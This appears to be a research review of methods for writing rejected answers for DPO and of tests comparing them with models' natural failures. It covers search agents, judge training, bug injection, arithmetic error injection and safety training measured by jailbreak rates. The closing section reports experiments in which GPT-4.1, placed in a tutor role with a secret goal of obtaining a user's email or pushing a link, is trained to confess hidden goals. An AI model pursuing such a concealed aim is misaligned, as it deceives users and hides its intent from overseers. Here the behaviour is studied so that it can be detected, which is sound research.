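GPT-5 received the image, the conversation so far, the agent's step and the correct final answer. It then wrote a separate wrong step for each of five failure modes that could apply:

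- answering before there is enough evidence
- using the wrong tool
- using the right tool with a vague query
- repeating an earlier search
- ignoring evidence in the image

The most important rule was to stay in character. The thought had to read as if the model believed it was doing the right thing, so the rule banned phrases such as "even though" and "I might mistakenly". The step also could not contain the correct final answer or refer to images that did not exist. Another rule required "the kind of mistake a real small model would make, not a strawman".

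A program then checked every wrong step and threw out any that contained formatting errors, giveaway phrases, the correct answer or references to missing images. It also threw out steps that didn't fit their failure mode, such as a "wrong tool" step that didn't use a different tool. With an early version of the prompt, an audit found problems in 54% of a sample. After Khaki and colleagues added the rules about staying in character and using only existing images, the figure on the same sample fell to 0%.

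The audit measured whether the wrong steps followed rules like these, not whether Qwen would ever take such steps. GPT-5 wrote predictions of a small model's mistakes, and the researchers didn't compare them with the small models' own steps. A written negative could therefore pass every check and still show a mistake that Qwen never makes. The rule against strawmen matters most for resemblance, but a program that checks only the text can't enforce it.

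The models' most common failure before DPO was to give no final answer, often because they used up their five steps. None of the five failure modes covered this directly. Repeated searches can contribute to it, but answering too early is almost the opposite problem.

#### What the training achieved

About 324,000 pairs passed the checks, and the researchers trained on the roughly 234,000 that were short enough to fit in memory. They then tested the models on 1,240 questions from four test sets.

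| Model | Average score | Correct | Wrong subject | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B before DPO | 28.4% | 232 | 383 | 514 |
| 2B after DPO | 29.4% | 231 | 394 | 505 |
| 4B before DPO | 29.0% | 248 | 298 | 587 |
| 4B after DPO | 30.8% | 254 | 362 | 511 |

The last three columns show numbers of questions. The remaining answers were partly right or wrong in some other way. "Wrong subject" means the model named the wrong person, place or thing.

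These gains are too small to be reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the 4B model was 25.4% to 32.5% before DPO and 27.4% to 34.1% after. The 2B model's average rose even though the model got one fewer question right, because the average gives a set of 59 questions the same weight as a set of 500.

DPO changed how the 4B model failed more than it changed its score. The model left 76 fewer questions unanswered, but it named the wrong subject 64 more times and gave only 6 more correct answers. For example, when asked about a plant in a garden bed, the model ran out of steps while still searching before DPO. Afterwards, it confidently named broadleaf plantain, but the plant was coreopsis. Training against premature answers had not stopped the model from committing to a guess, and the examples of repeated and vague searches may have pushed it towards answering sooner.

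This is a weak test of whether realism helps. Khaki and colleagues used a very low learning rate because the usual DPO settings made the 2B model collapse early in training, and the low rate alone could explain small gains. They also didn't compare their negatives with cruder ones or with the small models' own mistakes. They call training on real on-policy preferences the natural next step.

### An illustration: one question and three bad answers

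One test question shows a steel-arch bridge and asks what year it officially opened. It is the Bridge of the Americas in Panama, which opened in 1962. The first two answers in the table are invented for illustration. The third is a shortened version of the 4B model's actual answer before DPO, given after a search had returned a page giving the date as October 12, 1962.

| Kind of answer | Answer | Tells |
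|---|---|---|
| Caricature | Even though the page says 1962, I'll answer that this bridge opened in 1492. | "Even though" and "I'll answer that" admit the mistake, and the year is absurd. |
| In character | This is the Bridge of the Americas in Panama. It officially opened in 1964. | None in the wording |
| Natural failure | This is the Bridge of the Americas in Panama. It officially opened on October 2, 1962. | None in the wording |

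If the rejected answer is the caricature, a model can lower the DPO loss just by avoiding the phrase "even though" or any year before the car was invented. The in-character answer differs from a good answer only in the year, so the model can lower the loss only through the year it gives.

But the 4B model got the year right. It also added a day, which nobody had asked for, and got that wrong. The in-character answer therefore looks like the natural failure but contains a different error. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found a similar difference on a larger scale. A model trained to produce plausible wrong reasoning mostly got facts, theorems or definitions wrong, whereas ordinary sampled errors were mostly errors of logic.

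The rules in *LiteSearch-VL* would also have excluded this natural failure, because a rejected step must not contain the correct answer and this one contains "1962". The rule keeps correct answers from being labelled as bad, but it also blocks answers that get the main point right and a detail wrong. Before DPO, the judge put 104 of the 4B model's answers in this category, about a tenth of all its answers that were not fully right.

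After DPO, the model answered the bridge question with the year alone. Khaki and colleagues attribute this to the examples of premature answers and ignored images. If they are right, training against one kind of mistake fixed another, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

### Good answers to a different question

An earlier method produces bad answers without asking a model to write badly. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train an AI judge without human labels. A language model answers a user's request normally. It then writes a modified request that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical", along with a high-quality answer to it. That second answer serves as the bad answer to the original request. If the user asked for a vegetarian lasagne, the bad answer might be an excellent recipe for a beef lasagne.

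The Meta researchers started with about 20,000 requests that called for reasoning. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the answers, and the researchers trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge them. For each pair of answers, they sampled 15 written judgments, kept one that picked the intended winner, and fine-tuned the judge on it. They therefore used the bad answers to check the judge's verdicts, and the judge learned to write reasoning that led to the right ones.

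On RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better of two answers, Llama scored 75.4 before training. The indirect method raised this to 83.8. When Wang and colleagues asked directly for a bad answer to the original request and otherwise trained the same way, the score was 80.7. Asking directly gave almost two thirds of the indirect method's improvement. Repeating the indirect method for five rounds brought the score to 88.3.

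The indirect method may do better because its answers contain fewer signs that they were made bad on purpose. A model that is asked for a bad answer has to make it bad somehow, and the easiest ways are often conspicuous. The indirect method has the model answer a different question well, so the result should be as fluent and confident as a good answer. A judge can find its fault only by comparing it with the original request. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because nobody counted those signs in either set. The method also isn't completely indirect, because the prompt asks for an answer that is "not a good response to the original user question".

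The method mainly produces answers to a question close to the one asked, which are the "boundary failures" that *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* describes. It would produce invented citations and faulty proofs only by accident.

The two requests can also be so close that the supposedly bad answer is right. In one published example, the user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers do the same calculation and arrive at 35%. The judge finds no error in either and prefers the one that uses the phrase "percentage difference". Keeping only judgments that pick the intended winner doesn't remove pairs like this. A judge that guessed at random would pick the intended winner at least once in 15 attempts with probability

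$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{15}\approx 99.997\%.$$

In programming, a version of the same idea produces real mistakes. In *BugPilot* (2025), researchers used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to make bugs in two ways. They either told it to introduce a bug, or asked it to add a feature and kept the result if the change broke an existing test. Bugs of the second kind arise while the agent is trying to write working code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) turns an agent's failed repairs into new bugs for it to fix.

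### Starting from real errors

Developers can also build bad answers from mistakes that models have already made. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained models to compare two accounts of the same event and list the statements that agree, conflict, or appear in only one account. They used the existing correct list for each task as the chosen answer.

For the rejected answer, they first looked at the list from a weaker model, LLaMA-3.2-1B. They used this list if it left out correct items, added wrong ones or replaced some correct items with wrong ones. Otherwise, they made a small edit to the correct list, using other statements from the same two accounts.

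They also took care that length would not give the bad answer away. If the correct list has $|G|$ items, a list with missing or extra items may differ from it in length by at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{round}(0.25\,|G|)\big),$$

which is two items for a list of eight. Replacements keep the length about the same, so the researchers gave them the largest share, between 45% and 55% of the rejected answers depending on the task.

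This control makes the bad answers less like real failures. The weaker model made some kinds of error more often than others, but Hossain and Karmaker set their own proportions instead. A model that mostly leaves items out would therefore train mainly on replacements. The real errors also came from LLaMA-3.2-1B, not from the four models being trained. The small edits use whole statements, so they can't reproduce a mistake like picking out the right passage but copying it inexactly. Such mistakes were the most common kind, at 22.7%, in a sample of 300 errors by Gemma-4-31B, a much larger model.

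DPO improved the lists of agreeing statements for all four models, by 5.6 to 13.9 points over the best prompt without training, on a score that penalizes both missing and wrong items. But it worsened the lists of conflicting statements for three of the four models. Qwen-3-8B's score on these fell from 22.7 to 18.6, while ordinary fine-tuning on the correct lists raised it to 50.8.

Hossain and Karmaker suggest that DPO had too little to learn from when two lists differed in only a few items. If so, making a bad answer very similar to the good one can weaken the training signal. But they didn't try DPO with any other kind of rejected list, so the problem may have been DPO itself.

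#### Using several wrong solutions at once

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses several of a model's own errors together. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, not a version of RLCD, despite the similar name. It doesn't create preference pairs, but it shows how a model reacts when its prompt contains a wrong solution.

The model solves each problem eight times, and a program checks the final answers. A frozen copy of the model then goes through each solution with a reference solution in its prompt. The reference is a correct solution $y_c$ in one case and, in four others, a different wrong solution $y_{w,k}$ that the model produced for the same problem. The prompt presents every reference as correct, in identical wording. For each word $y_t$ of the solution under review, the method computes

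$$e_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_c,y_{<t})-\log\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{w,k},y_{<t}).$$

A positive value means the word is more likely after the correct reference than after the wrong ones. The final answer determines whether training encourages or discourages the whole solution, and $e_t$ adjusts how strongly it does so at particular words.

Pan and colleagues use four wrong solutions because wrong solutions vary much more than correct ones. Suppose the solution under review confuses area with perimeter, but the wrong reference drops a minus sign. That reference doesn't make the confusion more likely, so $e_t$ may be positive or negative. When the researchers deliberately picked the least similar wrong reference, the average signal had the wrong sign for 51% of incorrect solutions. With four references, this fell to under 8%. Part of the improvement must come from no longer picking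 the least similar reference.

The models trained with more wrong references also scored higher. Qwen3-4B averaged 78.4 on mathematics and 68.2 on logic puzzles with four wrong references, 76.8 and 64.4 with one, and 74.8 and 61.5 with only the correct reference.

The experiment also suggests where tells come from. Adding a correct reference to the prompt changed the log-probability of style words, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", by 0.263 on average, but that of numbers and mathematical symbols by only 0.083. The added text therefore affected the model's style more than its calculations. Comparing correct and wrong references in the same wording narrowed this gap, because they shared much of the effect on style. An instruction to fail could affect style similarly, which would support RLCD's rule about similar prompts.

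A developer could apply the same idea to written negatives by showing the writer several of the trained model's real errors and asking for a similar one. Pan and colleagues didn't try this, since their method only scores solutions the model has already written.

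## How closely written failures match real ones, and whether a match is enough

An audit like the one in *LiteSearch-VL* covers only the text of written negatives, so it can't show whether the model would ever give such answers. Checking this directly requires a sample of the model's natural failures for comparison. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 include such a sample, and those that do usually apply only one or two of the four tests below.

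| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the model is to give the written negative under the ordinary prompt | The model's word probabilities, and natural failures to compare with | Kinds of failure that are absent from the written set |
| How far apart the frequencies of error types are | A list of error types, and a person or model to label each failure | Tells, and errors that occur on the wrong prompts |
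| Whether a classifier can tell written negatives from natural failures | Hundreds of examples of each, ideally on the same prompts | Subtle differences, and whether the difference it finds matters |
| Whether the written negatives for each prompt contain the errors the model makes on that prompt | Many sampled answers to every prompt | Differences in frequency and wording |

### Likelihood under the ordinary prompt

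A developer can have a model write a negative, delete the instruction to fail, and compute how likely the model was to write the same words without it. Any long answer is improbable, so it makes sense to average over the words. For an answer of $T$ words, the average probability per word is

$$\bar p(y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right).$$

This number means little by itself. The developer has to calculate it for natural failures too and see how far the two ranges overlap.

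An average can also hide the error. Suppose an answer has 99 ordinary words, each with a probability of 0.7, and one wrong word with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The average falls only from 0.70 to 0.64, although the model would almost never make that mistake. When a method inserts an error into a good answer, the probability of the first wrong word is more informative.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HSCR*, made a similar measurement for models that answer questions about medical images. They had GPT-4o and LLaVA-Med1.5, an open medical model, each write rejected answers for the same captioned images. LLaVA-Med1.5 gave most of GPT-4o's answers a "sampling probability" below 0.5 and most of its own answers one above 0.6.

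Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these figures. They can't be probabilities of whole answers, because 100 words with a probability of 0.6 each have a joint probability of about $10^{-22}$. If they are averages per word, the gap is larger than it looks, because raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a 100-word answer about 80 million times as likely. But the answers came from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an instruction to fail. The gap in *Long Listening Thoughts*, the audio study, was small.

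Jiang and colleagues also trained the medical model on each kind of rejected answer. To make their own rejected answers, they hid 70% of the image data from the model, found the words whose scores changed most, and replaced them with words that depended little on the image. The model's average over six scores on medical questions was 42.9 before training, 43.3 after training with GPT-4o's rejected answers and 46.9 after training with theirs.

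Most of that gain came from training the model to rank the rejected answers against each other, which is also part of the full method. Without that ranking, the average was 43.9, so the fairer comparison is a gain of 1.0 points for on-policy rejected answers against GPT-4o's 0.4.

### How often each kind of error occurs

The counselling study by Chen and colleagues shows how to compare frequencies. They classified 235 of Qwen2.5-7B's replies and found 163 failures, of which 142 (87%) were confrontations, 8 (5%) were capitulations and 13 (8%) were collapses.

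Suppose a developer writes a set of negatives split evenly between confrontation and capitulation, the two failures for which Chen and colleagues wrote prompts. The total variation distance measures how far this set is from the real failures. If $P_k$ is the share of natural failures of type $k$ and $Q_k$ the share of written negatives of that type, it is

$$\delta(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_k\left|P_k-Q_k\right|.$$

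The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no type in common. In this case,

$$\delta=\tfrac12\big(|0.87-0.50|+|0.05-0.50|+|0.08-0|\big)=\tfrac12\,(0.37+0.45+0.08)=0.45.$$

The developer would have to replace 45% of the written negatives with other types to match the mix of types in the model's failures. Coverage by type does not reflect this mismatch. It is 92%, because confrontation and capitulation make up 150 of the 163 failures.

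The same written set is 0.32 from Qwen3-8B's failures and 0.34 from Llama-3.1-8B's. But the real failures of Qwen2.5 and Llama are also 0.33 apart. By this measure, a developer training Llama would find that Qwen2.5's real failures match Llama's about as poorly as the evenly split written set does.

The result depends on the list of types. Confrontation includes lecturing, warning and shaming. If Qwen2.5 mostly lectures and the written counsellor mostly shames, both count as confrontation and the measure doesn't show the difference. Splitting a type into finer ones can raise the distance but never lower it, and it takes more data. Two samples of 100 failures from the same model, spread evenly over ten types, would differ by about 0.17 through chance alone.

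A model's failure profile also changes with the conditions. Qwen3 rolled with resistance in 52% of its replies when Chen and colleagues sampled with a lot of randomness, and in 85% when it always took the most likely next word. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for detecting invented facts, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that the rates and forms of natural errors vary across models and settings. They class some tests as "semi-natural" because the designers provoke real errors, for example by withholding information the model needs. These tests contain real failures, but too many of the kind the designers provoked. A developer should therefore measure the profile under the settings in which people will use the model.

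#### Instructed and accidental bugs from one model

*BugPilot* offers a rare comparison between the bugs a model writes on instruction and those the same model causes by accident. A language model sorted the bugs into ten types. Most of the bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote on instruction were of two types: errors in tracking a program's state, and errors in copying or modifying shared data. The bugs it caused while trying to add features were spread more evenly across the types, much as human programmers' bugs are.

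The wording of the instruction probably caused much of this skew. It listed five kinds of bug that Claude might introduce, all involving state or shared data. A different list might have produced a different skew, so this is evidence about one prompt more than about instructed errors in general.

The instructed bugs were closer in size to human bugs than the accidental ones were. The code change averaged 435 tokens for instructed bugs, 394 and 353 for two collections of human bugs, and 4,376 for accidental bugs. Claude's accidental bugs were part of whole new features, with new files and documentation. Which set looks more realistic therefore depends on what the developer compares.

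The better match in type brought a small benefit at most. The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on other bug repairs and trained it further on Claude's repairs of the new bugs. Repairs of accidental bugs raised its score on a test of real software problems from 49.9% to 51.9%, while repairs of instructed bugs left it at 49.9%. A 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same kind of training on repairs of accidental bugs. Both models were trained to repair bugs, not to avoid making them, so the results are weak evidence about preference pairs.

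#### Telling a model which frequencies to use

A developer who knows the failure profile could put it in the instruction, but a model may not follow that instruction. In *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to add language learners' mistakes to essays in set proportions. They compared the result with the target using cosine similarity, which is 100% when the proportions are identical. When they asked for all error types at once, similarity never exceeded 20%. On the same measure, the evenly split counselling set would score 74% against Qwen2.5's failures.

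Similarity rose to as much as 86% when the researchers asked for fewer error types per essay or dropped types that confused GPT-4o. They eventually had GPT-4o insert one type at a time. They were trying to match a profile of human mistakes, but the same difficulty could arise with a model's failures. Inserting each type separately lets a developer control the proportions, but not where each error occurs.

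### Telling the two apart with a classifier

A classifier can pick up differences that are missing from any list of error types. The developer trains it on labelled examples of written negatives and natural failures, then measures its accuracy on new ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50%. The best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

$$\frac{1+\delta}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is now the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole answers. If a classifier gets 90% of a large new sample right, the distance is at least about 0.8.

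Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because the classifier may be too simple or have too few examples. High accuracy can also be misleading. If every written negative lacks a final full stop and every real failure has one, a classifier can separate them perfectly even when the errors are the same. The developer has to find out which features the classifier relies on, for instance by removing differences like this one and retraining it.

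*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) connects this test to what can go wrong in training. A classifier can separate two distributions perfectly only if they don't overlap. In the paper's image experiment, a classifier separated real pictures from generated ones with very high confidence, though not perfectly. The researchers then trained another classifier on correct labels for generated images and reversed labels for real ones. It performed badly on real images, and a developer who tested it only on generated ones would not have noticed the problem.

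According to the paper's theory, enough data should rule out such a model if the generated images cover everything that occurs among real ones. This is an argument for coverage, but it applies as the data grow without limit and gives no guarantee for a training set of ordinary size.

An easier check looks only for signs that a wrong answer is deliberate. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) includes a prompt for screening the answers of a model that has been told to "give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions". Only wrong answers that sound natural and confident pass. The screening model sorts the rest into refusals, correct answers, and wrong answers with any hint that the mistake is deliberate.

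Like the *LiteSearch-VL* audit, this check doesn't test whether a model would make the mistake. "The capital of France is Nairobi" should pass because it is wrong, confident and free of commentary, but comparing it with the model's real trivia errors would immediately show that it is unrealistic.

### Coverage prompt by prompt

Bad answers written for training can have the right frequency of each error type but put the errors in the wrong places. Suppose a model drops a carry in 30% of hard additions and 0.1% of easy ones, and one addition in ten is hard. About 97% of its dropped carries then occur in hard additions. If a developer inserts dropped carries at random, only 10% fall in hard additions. A comparison of error types would still show a perfect match, since every error in both sets is a dropped carry.

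To detect this, the developer has to sample the model many times on each prompt and check whether its errors also occur among the written negatives for that prompt. If an error occurs in 5% of answers to a prompt, it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 59,000 answers for 1,000 prompts. A developer who collects and labels that many answers could use the failures among them as sampled negatives instead of writing negatives. The test is therefore practical mainly on a small subset of prompts, or where a program can check the answers.

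### An experiment with near-complete coverage

Arithmetic allows such checks. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, used it to measure coverage at individual steps and to test whether good coverage is enough. (They are not the team behind *OS-Oracle*.)

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could learn to recover from its own mistakes if its training data contained artificial ones. They took the idea from self-driving cars. One driving system, trained only on good driving, gradually drifted on the road until it straddled the lane line. Its developers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

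They used three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, and two tasks that the models solved step by step. One was multiplying four-digit numbers. The other was a four-by-four Sudoku in which each step of the correct solution fills a cell that has only one possible number left.

The researchers trained one version of each model only on correct solutions and a second version on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors. To create each error, a program inserted a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before the correct step. The second version learned to write the admission and the correction. The researchers left the wrong step out of the loss so that the model would not learn to make the error.

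To make the errors realistic, the researchers trained models on correct solutions, read the mistakes those models made, and wrote a program to imitate them. In half of the faulty additions, the program wrongly added or dropped a carry. In the other half, it changed one or two digits or added a small random number to the result. The researchers adjusted the frequencies by trial and error on a separate model. For Sudoku, half the errors were invalid moves and half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers.

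#### What they measured

To check whether the program's errors in multiplication included the model's real ones, Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions with calculation errors from the version trained only on correct solutions. They cut each solution off just before the first wrong step and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. In 70% of Qwen's cases, the program produced the exact error more than 15% of the time.

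Despite this match, training with injected errors helped little. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than five points. Sudoku accuracy rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

To find out why, the researchers gave the second version unfinished solutions that ended in a mistake made either by the program or by the version trained only on correct solutions. They checked whether its next step noted the mistake and the step after that corrected it.

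| Model and task | Response | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognized the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | Recognized the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognized the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

Sudoku shows the largest drop, but the researchers measured coverage only in multiplication. Gemma's multiplication results are therefore better evidence that coverage is not enough. The program could reproduce 99% of Gemma's errors, yet Gemma detected only a fifth of them. Qwen's multiplication was the mildest case. Qwen usually detected its natural errors but often could not fix them. When it failed to correct one, it repeated the original error a quarter of the time.

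#### Why natural errors were harder

Wu and colleagues first suspected that models failed to recognize their natural errors in multiplication because checking a step is about as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because checking a move there is much easier than finding one. Models still failed to recognize their natural errors, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation.

Their main explanation is that natural errors depend on context. The program places an error at a random step, usually one that the model would have got right. If the model works out the step again, it gets a different result and can detect the mistake. A natural error occurs where the model itself miscalculates, so working out the step again may give the same wrong result. Qwen's repeated errors fit this explanation.

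The near-complete coverage shows only that the program could produce the model's natural errors. The model was rarely trained on them in the places where it makes them. To see whether the natural error would appear, the researchers generated 10,000 errors for a single step. Training used only about 100,000 errors for the whole task, and there are 81 million possible multiplications of two four-digit numbers.

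Natural errors cluster at steps the model finds hard, where any error may be harder to spot. The researchers did not report testing the model on errors injected at those same steps, though they had generated such errors to measure coverage. This simple control would show how much of the drop comes from the step and how much from the error itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also compares injected errors with genuine ones, but the two kinds come from different mathematics problems, so difficulty could again explain a gap.

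Another possibility is that the models learned to write "Ah! I made a mistake" after any step they had assigned a low probability. This shortcut would work well on injected errors, which are often improbable under the model, but it would fail on natural errors, which are not improbable under the model that makes them. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, but they could easily compute the likelihood of each wrong step and compare it with the model's response.

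Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to insert more realistic errors. In early experiments, the models often wrote openly that they were making a mistake, or made implausible errors. The paper gives no rates for these problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that carefully chosen examples in the prompt might help, but they say that choosing examples and adjusting how often each error appears would start to look like building the error program by hand.

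### What carries over to preference optimization

Wu and colleagues' experiment used supervised training with errors from a program, not preference optimization with negatives that a model wrote. It also aimed to teach the models to notice a mistake after making it, whereas DPO tries to make the mistake less likely.

This difference could make coverage more useful in DPO. If a written negative contains the error the model makes on that prompt, DPO can make the error rarer even if the model would never have recognized it. So the poor recognition rates don't show that preference training on the same errors would fail.

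The problem of where errors are placed does apply here. In the addition example, 90% of the inserted errors are in easy additions, where the model almost never drops a carry. Training against those errors helps only if what the model learns from them generalizes to hard additions. Neither coverage nor a matching failure profile guarantees that it will.

High scores on artificial errors are also poor evidence of progress in both kinds of training, as the Sudoku results and the reward accuracy in the counselling experiment showed. A developer who trains on written negatives can get better evidence by sampling the model under the ordinary prompt before and after training and counting its natural failures of each type.

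## What a mismatch does to robustness and generalization

Counting a model's natural failures before and after training shows whether the training worked on the prompts the developer chose, but users will send other prompts. If training works better when rejected answers resemble real failures, the benefit should carry over to unfamiliar prompts, and training should leave the model's other abilities intact.

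The evidence on how a mismatch affects robustness and generalization is divided and mostly indirect. Researchers have usually varied which model wrote an answer, not whether someone told the model to answer badly.

### Safety training with answers from several models

Some of the largest effects appear in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *Weaver* or SIMA) trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They always used DPO and the same 10,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, and varied only the source of the two answers to each prompt.

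They then gave each model 100 harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of replies that were jailbreaks for three of the models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
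| A larger model's | The trained model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 |
| Best from a pool of eleven models | Worst from the same pool | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| The dataset's preferred answer | The dataset's rejected answer | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| The trained model's best | The trained model's worst | 16 | 3 | 29 |

All six models were safest after training on pairs made entirely from their own answers. The effect seems specific to safety. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general prompts, scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly depended on the source of the answers.

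This is evidence for on-policy pairs, but not for on-policy rejected answers. In the two worst rows, the rejected answers came from the model in training, yet the dataset's original pairs, which contained none of that model's answers, worked much better. The problem seems to be the contrast between the model's own answer and one from a different model.

Another possible cause is that nobody checked the pairs in those two rows. GPT-4o's answer was automatically the chosen one, even if the trained model had properly refused. This probably happened, because the models had already been through some safety training. Comparing the eleven-model pool with the models' own pairs is fairer, because a reward model picked both answers in each. The gap between them ranges from 2 to 15 points across the six models, and with only 100 requests the smaller differences could be chance. The ranking also depends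 on the measure. If every reply without a stock refusal phrase counts as a jailbreak, the eleven-model pool does at least as well as the models' own pairs on all six.

### How a model can learn style instead of safety

To find out why GPT-4o's answers worked so badly, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an answer, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the trained model's almost perfectly. When both answers came from the trained model, the scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped much more. Similarly, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers but fell slowly with the model's own pairs.

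A simple model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the implied reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight in the DPO gradient, so the first step changes the feature weights by

$$\Delta w\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big].$$

Suppose one feature is 1 for GPT-4o's style and 0 for the trained model's, and another is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The style differs in every pair. If GPT-4o's answer is safer in only 20% of pairs and equally safe in the rest, training initially raises the reward for style five times as fast as the reward for safety. By the time style alone has created a reward gap of 3, safety has contributed at most 0.6. Every pair now has a weight below 5%, so the model learns little more. It has mostly learned to write like GPT-4o, which it can do while helping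 with a harmful request.

Across the six models and seven kinds of training data, jailbreaks were rarest when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels. Easily separated pairs aren't always bad, because a classifier should be able to tell the answers apart if every chosen one is a refusal and every rejected one gives dangerous help.

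They couldn't identify the feature responsible. One set of pairs produced 51% jailbreaks. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the two answers, 53% when they kept only equally relevant answers, and 60% when they removed stray formatting. The classifier therefore shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the models used it.

The mismatch in this study is between answers from different models, not between answers to different prompts. RLCD avoids a mismatch between models, but its instructions can leave telltale signs in the answers. The same kind of classifier could help a developer find them.

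#### A more direct test of the style shortcut

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, changed how DPO treats style and measured the effect. They had trained Llama-3.1-8B on facts that change over time and wanted it to give the fact that was true in a given period. The chosen answers were correct and followed a fixed template. The rejected answers were the model's own, but about 85% of them were also correct, so most pairs differed only in style.

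Standard DPO lowered the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%. By training against the model's style, it had also pushed down knowledge that the model had just acquired. The researchers then reversed every pair whose rejected answer was correct, so that the model's own wording won. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, giving each reversed pair the weight $p/(1-p)$ makes the pressure on style cancel:

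$$p\cdot1-(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}=0.$$

Here $p$ was 0.148, so each reversed pair counted about a sixth as much as a normal one. Accuracy rose to 98.2%. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Mislabelled pairs seem to be only part of the explanation. In a separate test on questions about stories, leaving out the pairs whose rejected answers were correct brought accuracy to 56.5%, about the same as before DPO, while reversing such pairs raised it to 59.2%. The correctly labelled pairs still favoured the template over the model's style, and reversed pairs may offset that preference. But reversal also directly rewards correct answers in the model's own words, and the method includes a penalty if those answers become less likely, so the offset may account for only part of the gain.

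The shortcut arose even though these rejected answers were on-policy, because the chosen answers looked different from them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature and to label each version as preferred half the time.

### Confessing mistakes the model would never make

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that training on unrealistic mistakes can generalize more broadly than training on real ones. They trained GPT-4.1 with a supervised method called self-report fine-tuning, which aims to make the model admit to hidden goals when an investigator asks. In each training conversation, the model answers a factual question and the user asks whether it lied. Half of the answers are wrong, and the model admits to those and stands by the rest.

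The researchers asked GPT-4.1 each question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. They then built two training sets from these questions, one with wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given and the other with wrong multiple-choice options it had never picked ("foreign mistakes").

One test closely resembled the training. The researchers started the model's reply with a right or wrong answer, told the model to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and later asked whether it had been truthful. They scored it by subtracting the confession rate after right answers from the rate after wrong ones. The model scored 48 points after training on mistakes that weren't its own and 5 after training on its own mistakes, which was no better than with no training.

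The other test was further from the training. GPT-4.1 acted as a tutor with a secret goal, either getting the user's email address or steering the user to a particular link. The version trained on foreign mistakes came close to the top score for admitting the goal when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably revealed the goal in response to open-ended questions. The version trained on its own mistakes did much worse.

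Training on foreign mistakes also damaged the model's knowledge. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer, the model trained on foreign mistakes was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. The original model got 9% wrong when tested again, presumably because its answers vary between attempts. Chaurasia and colleagues blame the first half of the training conversations, where the model learns to give wrong answers. The damage shouldn't carry over directly to DPO, which makes wrong answers less likely.

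#### Two explanations that failed

GPT-4.1 may treat its own mistakes as true, in which case retracting them would teach it nothing about admitting a falsehood. To test this, the researchers built two more training sets from the model's own mistakes. It had given the wrong answer in an average of 13% of attempts in one set and 65% in the other. If the explanation were right, training on the rarer mistakes should have worked better. Both sets led to nearly the same score on the hidden-goal test, far below the score from training on mistakes that were not the model's own.

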